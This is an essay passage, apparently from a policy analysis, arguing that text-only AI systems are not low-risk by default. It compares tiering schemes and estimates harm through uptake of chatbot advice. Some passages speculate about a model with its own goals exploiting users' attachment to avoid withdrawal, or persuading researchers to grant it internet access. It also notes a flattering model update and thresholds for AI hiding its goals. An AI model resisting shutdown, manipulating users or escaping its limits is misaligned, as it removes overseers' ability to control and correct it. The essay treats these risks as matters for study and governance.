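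Making a system text-only does little to reduce this number, whatever its true value, because the models in the laboratory trial contributed only advice. Some of the models could search the web, which a strictly text-only system cannot do, but so could their users.

### Knowledge that is dangerous to disclose

Even with excellent instructions, someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practice. Other dangerous knowledge is easier to use because the only equipment it requires is a computer. One example is cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them.

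On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, because they lie in the mathematics. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. The companies named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

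Outsiders therefore can't judge how much damage a full disclosure would do. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The US government's notices of 2 December were hard to reconcile. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies including the National Security Agency (NSA) found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, even though nobody had published an attack.

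Finding such a weakness may well take an agent. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from its claimed sender. The research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. A project that long would be very difficult for a chatbot that cannot run a calculation and use the result, though a short mathematical argument might not need tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have not revealed how their models found the weaknesses they announced in December.

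Once an attack exists, though, anyone can pass it on as text. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because you can send someone the code and they can check that it recovers secret keys. That attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, which no production system uses, but a similar attack on a widely used scheme would be just as easy to send. The recipient would need a target and perhaps a lot of computing power, but not the agent that discovered the attack.

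Suppose a company uses a model to find a serious weakness and then trains a chatbot on its internal research papers. The chatbot has no tools, but when a user asks how an attack would work, it explains the method, writes a program and corrects the user's mistakes. Once the user has the program, neither sandboxing the chatbot nor shutting it down would contain the attack. If the weakness affects encryption, an attacker could also read messages they recorded years ago.

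The need for hands-on skill would also offer less protection than it did in the biology laboratory. The user only has to run a program, not keep cells alive for weeks, and can paste any error message back into the chat. Someone without the skill to design an attack may therefore still be able to carry one out.

The measures that Anthropic and OpenAI announced fit this problem much better than agent controls. Besides restricting access to the findings, the companies have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a chatbot and an agent can both explain the attack, the chatbot needs these safeguards as much as the agent does.

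Secrecy has drawbacks too. Organisations that don't know which algorithms are weak may replace the wrong systems first, and every other laboratory knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses and warn defenders, but not to let a public chatbot explain an attack before defenders have had time to switch algorithms.

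### Influence on many readers at once

A chatbot could contribute to a disaster by helping a single determined user with a weapon or an attack program. Its influence on people is a different kind of risk, which can become dangerous because so many of them get the same advice.

Suppose a million customers of a bank each ask a different human adviser whether their savings are safe, and 1% of the advisers wrongly recommend withdrawing everything. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, about 10,000 customers get the bad advice, usually within a couple of hundred of that number, and the bank can probably pay them all.

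In another version, every customer asks the same chatbot, and there is a 1% chance that it has picked up a false rumour and tells them all to withdraw their savings. The average number of customers who get bad advice is still 10,000, but now either all million customers get it or none do. Even if only a quarter of the million follow the advice, 250,000 customers try to withdraw their savings, and the bank may fail.

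A test that measured only how often the advice was wrong would give the human advisers and the chatbot the same score. The chatbot is more dangerous because its mistakes are correlated, and a bank run does far more damage than the same number of withdrawals spread over many years and many banks. Sienicki and Sienicki raise a similar concern that essential institutions may fail at the same time if they depend on the same models.

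Real chatbots are less uniform than the one in the example. Their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, and customers can choose among several companies. Human advisers also make correlated mistakes, since they read the same newspapers and follow the same guidelines. But critics can read a newspaper and object to it publicly, whereas they can't read private chatbot conversations. A chatbot's provider can, however, correct a mistake for everyone at once, which nobody can do with a million human advisers.

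An OpenAI update in April 2025 caused a mild case of correlated advice. It made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the company withdrew it within days. Human advisers also flatter people, but they don't all become more flattering at the same time.

Users have also taken action to keep a chatbot available. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested on social media and in petitions, some of them describing the loss of a friend. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It has since retired the model, so the protests only delayed its removal.

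Many of GPT-4o's users simply preferred its writing or had built their work around it, and customers have campaigned for discontinued soft drinks too. These campaigns are therefore not evidence that the model was trying to stay in service. But the protests changed what a company did with a model, and the model needed no tools for this because its users did everything. A shutdown control works only if the people in charge are willing to use it. If a company had to withdraw a popular model because of a newly discovered danger, and could not publish the details, users' attachment to the model might delay the withdrawal.

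A more capable model with its own goals could deliberately exploit such attachment. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper games, in which one person persuaded another to release a pretend AI, raised this possibility long ago. A model with millions of users would not need to persuade any particular gatekeeper, because a small share of sympathetic users might include an engineer, a journalist or an official. This remains speculative, and the persuasion experiments suggest that turning a large population against its own interests would be much harder than mobilising people who already agree.

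A system could also gain influence without any persuasion campaign. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how extensive delegation to AI might gradually reduce people's control over important institutions. For example, if a minister signs whatever a chatbot drafts, the chatbot's output determines the policy, even though the minister retains formal authority. They stress that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control, since people may still be able to reverse decisions and replace the system. Delegation would be an existential danger only if people lost every realistic way of doing so.

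### What developers' thresholds depend on

AI companies have had to decide which of these dangers depend on a model's tools. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two for chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain known weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Under both definitions, a model can cross the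 threshold by helping people who build the weapon themselves.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. The table lists some of them, from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), along with three of Anthropic's from 2026.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Does it require the model to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training | No |
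| Anthropic, new weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for a world-leading specialist | No |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Pursue goals autonomously and hide it, with extensive access to sensitive assets | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "high" | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | No |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "critical" | Find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human intervention, among other things | Yes |
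| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | No |

So the companies do treat action as important, but only for threats in which the model itself does the damage. A text-only deployment would largely escape the concern about autonomous misconduct because it has no access to sensitive assets. It would not escape the concern about weapons. (Anthropic's testers generally used Mythos 5.1 with web search and research tools, so the same model without them might be somewhat less helpful.)

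Several current models are at or near these thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 as a precaution, although it found it hard to be fully confident that the model had crossed even the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

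Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, has become harder to cross. It used to cover models that could significantly help threat actors to develop new weapons. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises the company for narrowing it to models that substitute for top specialists, since attackers face other obstacles besides a shortage of such people. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5*, another system card, that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Under the older wording it might well have. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Both would be good ideas for any threshold that a company writes, tests and applies to its own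 products.

The safeguards that follow from CB-1 include classifiers that check conversations in real time, limits on who can get an exemption from them, payments to people who find ways around them, and protection of the model's weights from theft. These are very different from agent controls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's two top products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or security research have to apply. Access to the dangerous capabilities therefore depends on who is asking and why. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first.

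Developers treat manipulation less consistently. Google DeepMind has a threshold for it, but in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Anthropic tests how well its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better on this test than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. But the test concerns an agent running a campaign, so it is of little use for estimating how a chatbot influences its own users.

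Even a good test of persuasion would miss the danger in the bank example, because the chatbot there is no more persuasive than a human adviser. A threshold that covered this danger would also have to depend on how many people rely on a model and what they rely on it for. A developer cannot learn this by testing the model before release.

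## What could replace the line?

Sorting AI systems by whether they act leaves out how many people rely on a model and what they rely on it for, which matter for everyday harm as well as for disasters. A regulator could instead sort systems by how freely they act, what the underlying model can do, what people use them for, how much control they have over their surroundings, or how much harm their outputs are likely to cause once people and software act on them.

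Two hypothetical systems, both running on the same model, help compare these bases. One is a health chatbot with no tools that answers 10 million questions a month. The other is an office agent at a single company that takes 20,000 actions a month, such as filing documents, updating customer records and booking rooms, all without prior approval.

| Basis | What it measures | Who can measure it | What it misses | How to game it |
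|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-space and autonomy | What the system may do without a person | The operator, from the configuration | Harm that people do on its advice | Add an approval step that nobody takes seriously |
| Model capability | The most the model can do | The developer, and outside testers with access | How many people use it, and for what | Test it without the best prompts and tools |
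| Use and influence on decisions | What the output is for, and how much is at stake | The provider, before release | Unplanned uses and the number of users | Describe the product modestly |
| Efficacy | Control over the surroundings, and how much those matter | Nobody yet, except by judgement | How readers respond | Argue that the system's influence is minor |
| Effective causal reach | Expected harm through people and software | The provider, with follow-up data | Rare disasters | Split one service into many small ones |

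### How freely a system acts

Singapore's risk factors are an example of this basis, but IMDA leaves organisations to weigh them without a score. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, turn similar factors into one. A company rates each of its AI systems from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and data sensitivity. A system that scores 3 on any dimension, or that runs with full autonomy, goes into Tier 3, the highest. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that a pile of low scores could not offset a single dangerous property. Only a system that scores 1 on everything qualifies for Tier 1, and the rest go into Tier 2. (ARC also uses an average score, but under these rules the average never changes the tier.)

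They illustrate the method with typical systems, including these:

| Type of system | Autonomy | Action authority | Blast radius | Reversibility | Data sensitivity | Total for all twelve | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Decision support | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Tool-using agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 3 |
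| Autonomous agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 28 | 3 |

ARC gives a decision-support system, such as one that suggests next steps to doctors, a higher tier than an agent that makes payments, but only because the decision-support system handles regulated data. If it worked from public guidelines and scored 1 on data sensitivity, it would drop to Tier 2, even though a wrong recommendation would hurt the patient just as much.

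Some of the scores also seem inconsistent with the rubric. The transaction agent gets 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", although Liu and colleagues describe such agents as executing purchases and payments. The rubric reserves a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, and that correction alone would move the agent to Tier 3. The knowledge assistant gets 1 for blast radius, although the examples include customer-facing systems and the rubric gives anything public-facing a 3. The health chatbot would therefore be in Tier 2 if a company copied the example and in Tier 3 if it followed the rubric. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and admit that scoring is subjective. That subjectivity matters more than usual here because a disagreement about one dimension can decide the tier.

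Even a strict reading of the rubric wouldn't help much to distinguish chatbots by risk, because it would put every public chatbot in Tier 3, including one that translates menus.

ARC also assigns controls according to a system's tier. Its examples for Tier 2 include a kill switch, which does little to limit harm from a knowledge assistant once the user has read the answer.

The easiest way to game tiers based on autonomy is to require approval for every action, which earns a system the lowest autonomy score even if nobody reads the requests. Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests that few people read them carefully.

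The raw trend in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is not good evidence that autonomy predicts harm. The registry sorts recorded failures by how autonomous the agent was. Its main counts imply that harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But 76 of the 83 assistant records come from researchers who reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and such records almost never involve harm. In the full catalogue, after an adjustment for how each failure came to light, the figures are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The adjustment relies on some groups of one or two records, so it doesn't show that autonomy is irrelevant.

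### What the model can do

Developers' capability thresholds for weapons already apply to text-only systems. Tiers based on such thresholds would put the health chatbot and the office agent together, because they run on the same model. That makes sense if the worry is that the model could help someone make a pathogen, but less sense for ordinary medical errors, since a test of the model can't show how many people will ask it about their chest pain.

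*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do if it had whatever resources it needed. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the resources it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more resources from its present position. For instance, a model without internet access may have the absolute capability to browse the web but not the contextual one.

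Restricting an AI system to text output reduces its contextual capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. The effect on its reachable capabilities depends on the people it talks to. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only connection to the world is a terminal that researchers use. If it could persuade them to give it internet access, its reachable capabilities would be much larger than its contextual ones. This scenario is speculation about future systems, but it shows why removing a model's tools may not stop it from regaining them.

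A model that passes a capability test has the ability being tested, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Sharkey and colleagues warn that behavioural tests alone can't conclusively rule an ability out. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute has said, for similar reasons, that it will not designate any system as "safe". A developer that wants a low tier can exploit this limitation of testing by using weak prompts and no tools, or by writing a threshold that its model does not quite meet.

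Sienicki and Sienicki point out that there is no agreed single scale for the capabilities that matter here. Developers deal with this by setting a separate threshold for each danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also objects that the model is "a decidedly suboptimal regulatory target" because powerful products now combine several models with other software and hardware. A regulator who tests each model separately may therefore miss what the combination can do.

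### What the answer is for

Medical regulators have had to rate software that only provides information for much longer than AI regulators have. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a grid for this in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The grid isn't binding and doesn't cover software that controls a hardware device. It places software with the greatest potential impact on patients in Category IV.

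| What the information is for | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing clinical management | I | I | II |
| Driving clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treating or diagnosing | II | III | IV |

The rows describe how closely the information is connected to a decision. Information to "treat or diagnose" leads to action immediately or soon. Information that "drives" management guides the next test or treatment, including triage. Information that "informs" doesn't trigger action in the near term. This resembles directness of impact, except that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine acts on the information.

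A program that only displays a result can therefore reach the top category. IMDRF puts software that analyses brain images of stroke patients in Category IV, because doctors need to know quickly whether the stroke involves a blockage or a bleed. Software that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in Category I. The health chatbot would be in Category III if it told people with chest pain whether to call an ambulance, and in Category IV if it diagnosed them. The office agent isn't medical, but booking rooms would surely be near the bottom of a similar grid for office work.

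IMDRF also counts a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without professional support. Having a person read the output therefore doesn't lower the category, and can raise it if that person is untrained and unsupported. IMDRF doesn't seem to apply this rule consistently. It puts a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in Category II, as an aid to treating a serious condition, but the rule would make it Category III if patients use it without professional support.

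The grid relies on a doubtful claim from IMDRF that users can detect a wrong recommendation when a condition isn't urgent. Participants in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues were in no danger and could take their time, yet they identified correct suggestions only slightly more often than chance would predict, so time may be necessary for catching errors but is evidently not enough.

Providers can game the grid by choosing their words, because the category depends on the manufacturer's own statement of what the software is for. Software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is cancerous is in Category IV, while software that supplies pictures and other data to supplement a doctor's diagnosis of the same lesion is in Category III. Sometimes the products really differ, but a company could also change "diagnoses" to "supports diagnosis" without changing its product. A general chatbot may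 have no medical purpose statement, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The EU deals with part of this problem by looking at advertisements as well as terms of service.

The grid also omits the number of users, so an app with fifty users and an app with fifty million get the same category. The Carnegie Endowment argues that tiering by use can be as onerous as regulating models, and often more so, because compliance costs may deter businesses from adopting AI at all. How onerous the grid would be would depend largely on how many uses regulators placed in the top two categories.

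### How much control a system has

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a measure that explicitly counts influence through people. They call it efficacy, meaning a system's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. The level depends on how much control the system has and on what kind of environment it works in:

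- A simulated environment is a closed-off space, such as a board game, that the operator can often reset.
- In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people, who interpret its output, decide what to do and do it.
- In a physical environment, the system handles tangible objects with no person in between.

| Type of environment | No control (observation only) | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
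|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A text-only system works in a mediated environment by definition, so it can reach E.4, while a machine with constrained control over physical objects reaches only E.3. A chatbot that reshaped how a whole country made decisions would therefore rank above a robot arm that moves parcels between two shelves, and level with a Waymo self-driving car, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate E.4. A scheme that ranks all systems that act above all systems that only write could not produce this ordering.

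Their ratings of actual language models are lower. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets E.2, because it can influence what people think and decide but can't act without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3. By analogy, the office agent would rank one level above the health chatbot, unless someone could show that the chatbot has more than constrained control over what its users do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention one possible metric, empowerment, which measures from 0 to 1 how far an agent's actions can influence what it perceives later. This works for a robot that pushes a box and then sees that the box has moved, but a chatbot perceives only what its users type. If a user takes the wrong pill on its advice and never comes back, the chatbot's empowerment in that conversation is close to zero, however much harm it did.

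The matrix also treats all readers alike. With the same degree of control, moving from a mediated environment to a physical one always adds exactly one level, whether the reader is a sceptical pharmacist or a frightened parent. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scoring scheme with examples from finance, applies a similar fixed reduction. It scores the impact of recommendations to a human decision-maker at 5 out of 10, however often people follow them, and that of direct access to a trading system without human confirmation at 10. It then scores human oversight separately, so the same person can lower two scores.

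A more awkward problem is that many agents don't fit any of the three environments. An agent that deletes a company's database isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to act for it, and touches no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as working mainly in a mediated environment, with some more direct influence through software. That is a reasonable workaround for one system, but the regulatory dispute is largely about agents that act directly through software, and the matrix would need a row for them.

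Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that adding speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. Scale seems the most urgent of these for chatbots, because even slight influence over each user can add up across many users.

### Estimating the harm directly

"Effective causal reach" is a working term, with no established definition, for the harm a system's outputs are likely to cause through people and software, compared with what would happen without the system. The idea draws on Sharkey and colleagues, who trace an AI system's effects back through the chain of causes that produced them. That chain includes the system's affordances, which are its resources and opportunities for influencing the world. The interfaces they list for this influence include robotic actuators and monitors "(and the people looking at them)".

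Sharkey and colleagues also count the number of people a system interacts with as an affordance. A chatbot that goes from a thousand testers to ten million customers gains affordances even if nobody gives it a tool. They recommend an audit before any such expansion, as they do before a developer connects a model to new software. They focus on catastrophes and offer no formula, so applying the idea to everyday harm goes beyond their proposal.

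A simple version of the estimate is:

expected harm = N × h × a × S − B

- N is the number of outputs in a given period, counting both answers and actions.
- h is the share of outputs that would cause harm if someone, or some software, carried them out.
- a is the uptake of those harmful outputs.
- S is the average loss when a harmful output is carried out, after people have reversed what they can.
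- B is the harm that would have happened without the system.

For the health chatbot, N is 10,000,000. Suppose h is 0.0009 and a is 0.6, illustrative figures based loosely on the share of potentially harmful messages and the reported uptake of high-stakes advice in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. The chatbot then produces 9,000 harmful answers a month, and people act on 5,400 of them.

For the office agent, N is 20,000, h is assumed to be the same, and a is 1 because the scaffold carries out every action. The result is 20,000 × 0.0009 × 1, or 18 harmful acts a month. The chatbot, which can't act by itself, leads to 300 times as many.

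The inputs could easily be wrong. Luettgau and colleagues reviewed by hand only the messages that their screening model had flagged, so the true h may be higher. In the other direction, the 60% describes advice that had passed the screening, and people might reject harmful advice more often. It is therefore worth checking how much the comparison depends on uptake:

| Uptake of the chatbot's harmful answers | Harmful acts a month | How much larger the agent's average loss must be for it to rank higher |
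|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,000 | More than 500 times |
| 60% | 5,400 | More than 300 times |
| 25% | 2,250 | More than 125 times |
| 10% | 900 | More than 50 times |
| 1% | 90 | More than 5 times |

The agent causes more harmful acts only if people carry out fewer than 0.2% of the chatbot's harmful answers. But the agent can also cause more total harm if each of its acts does more damage, which is quite plausible. Suppose a harmful act on the chatbot's advice costs £200 on average, mostly through wasted money and delayed appointments, for a total of £1.08 million a month. If each of the agent's mistakes does £10,000 of damage and backups recover 90% of it, the agent's monthly total is £18,000, or £180,000 without backups. If the agent instead makes irreversible payments with an average loss of £100,000, its total rises to £1.8 million, which ranks it above the chatbot.

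Tools and permissions still matter because they affect how much damage an action does and how much of it people can undo, but they don't determine the risk ranking by themselves.

The loss has to be an average over the harmful outputs that people act on. Suppose that 90% of harmful answers would cost £10 each and people follow 66% of these, while the other 10% would cost £10,000 each and people follow only 6%. Overall uptake is 60%, and the average loss over all harmful answers is £1,009. Multiplying these two averages gives about £605 per harmful answer, which overstates the chatbot's danger about ninefold. The correct figure is about £66, because people mostly ignore the advice that would cost £10,000.

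The unit of comparison matters too. The example compares a whole chatbot service with one company's agent. If the vendor sold the agent to 300 such companies, it would lead to 5,400 harmful acts a month, the same number as the chatbot. The agent is also riskier per output, since 0.09% of its outputs lead to harm, compared with 0.054% of the chatbot's. A regulator would have to count all copies of a product together. Otherwise, a provider could get a lower tier by splitting one service among a hundred subsidiaries.

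Subtracting the harm that would have happened without the system can change the result even more. If 4,000 of the 5,400 people would have found and followed equally bad advice online, the chatbot adds only 1,400 harmful acts. In the medical trial, chatbot users were no worse than the control group at choosing the right level of care, so the net figure for that decision could be close to zero. The agent should also be compared with a baseline. A clerk who made one mistake in every 1,000 actions would make 20 in the same month, two more than the agent.

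A regulator may not want to let a system's benefits cancel its harms in this way, because a patient whom a chatbot misled gains little from the help it gave someone else. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the older grid, focuses on describing a product's risks and leaves regulators to weigh them against its benefits when they assess it. The same approach would work here. A regulator could publish both gross and net harm, since a large gross harm may be worth reducing even if the benefits exceed it.

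### Averages and rare disasters

An average can make two very different systems look the same. Suppose one system kills ten people every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million. Both have ten expected deaths a year. Many people would want much stricter rules for the second, because nobody could learn from the disaster in time and a society might not recover from it.

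Ordinary testing can't settle such cases. If testers check 10,000 answers and find none that could contribute to a catastrophe, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten million answers a month, that could still mean up to about 3,000 such answers each month. To be equally confident that there was less than one a month, they would have to check about 30 million answers.

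Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally to multiplying a fixed set of factors for every kind of catastrophe, because this hides differences between the mechanisms. Deliberate misuse, for example, may need a dangerous answer and only one reader. If that reader wants to build a weapon, uptake across millions of ordinary users is irrelevant. In the bank run described earlier, the harm grows much faster than the number of people who follow the advice.

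These objections are right, and the formula should not be the only test. A regulator could borrow ARC's rule that a low score never offsets a high one. If a model crossed a capability threshold for weapons, the regulator would put its deployments in a high tier whatever their average harm, unless the operator could show that safeguards blocked access to the dangerous knowledge.

### Finding out what people do

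Nobody knows how often people will follow a new product's advice until they use it. Medical regulators have a similar problem with software failures, because there is no broad agreement on how to estimate their probability. IMDRF suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the rest of the risk from other factors.

A regulator could treat uptake the same way and assume at first that people carry out every harmful answer. For the health chatbot, this raises the monthly figure from 5,400 to 9,000, a fairly small error for this kind of estimate. If the true uptake is 1%, the assumption exaggerates the harm a hundredfold, which gives the provider a good reason to run a trial and prove that uptake is lower.

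Providers could also release a system in stages, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend for other reasons. The provider could measure how often the first few thousand users follow the system's advice, and the regulator could adjust the tier before millions more arrived. Early users may differ from later ones, so the provider would have to keep measuring.

IMDRF advises manufacturers to categorise software before they add any risk controls. By the same logic, a provider should measure uptake without its planned warning label. Otherwise it could promise a warning, get into a low tier and then face no duty to show that the warning works.

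Incident counts can't replace this kind of follow-up or give a value for h, because so many cases go unreported. For this reason, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses 695 incidents, draws no conclusions from differences in incident counts.

Companies' own disclosures are even less informative. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%). In half of the cases, they hadn't mentioned even the general type of risk before or after the incident. These omissions aren't necessarily illegal, since the filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors.

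Allmendinger and colleagues found that Tesla discloses the risk that people will rely too much on its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap leave the corresponding risks of their chatbots largely undisclosed. The filings also did not mention the relevant type of risk for any of the 65 incidents that harmed the information ecosystem. The evidence is limited because language models did most of the classifying and the study excludes private companies. Still, a regulator who relied on voluntary reports would probably hear about crashes long before bad advice. To estimate effective causal reach, the regulator would have to require providers to follow up with a sample of users.

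### Books and newspapers

By this measure, some books would look worse than the chatbot. If a diet book with a million readers contains one dangerous recommendation and 5% of the readers follow it, the book leads to 50,000 harmful acts. Yet hardly anyone thinks publishers should have to pass a safety assessment before printing a diet book.

Critics can correct a book or newspaper in public, and a reviewer can check a book once, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. A chatbot can also fit its advice to the reader, though in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, personal details raised reported uptake of the advice only slightly.

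Despite these differences, the book still leads to 50,000 harmful acts. The better reply is that a large reach doesn't settle whether the state should regulate something. Societies accept some harm from books for the sake of free expression, but they make exceptions for texts that people use like instruments. Drug regulators, for example, check the leaflet that comes with a medicine. A legislature first has to decide which AI outputs are more like a leaflet than a diet book. It can then use effective causal reach to help rank the systems it has chosen to regulate.

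### Combining the bases

Some recent proposals already use more than one basis. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) considers a system's capability, autonomy and domain of use. A system that operates for long periods with delegated authority moves towards the top tier even if its capability alone would put it lower. So does a system used in a high-consequence domain, such as biological design, critical infrastructure or "mass communication at scale". A system without tools can therefore also get a high tier because of what people use it for.

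A regulator could combine these bases, using each for what it does best. The intended use would set the first tier, on something like the medical grid, because a provider knows the intended use before release. A capability threshold could raise that tier, and follow-up data on uptake and losses could raise or lower it. The action-space would mainly determine which controls the operator needs.

The health chatbot would start in a high tier because people might ask it whether to call an ambulance. Its provider would have to test it with lay users and check its answers, but would not need a sandbox. If a year of follow-up showed that people almost never acted on its harmful answers, the regulator could lower the tier. The office agent would start in a low tier with limited permissions and an action log. It would move up if its vendor sold it to hundreds of companies or let it make payments that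 nobody could reverse.
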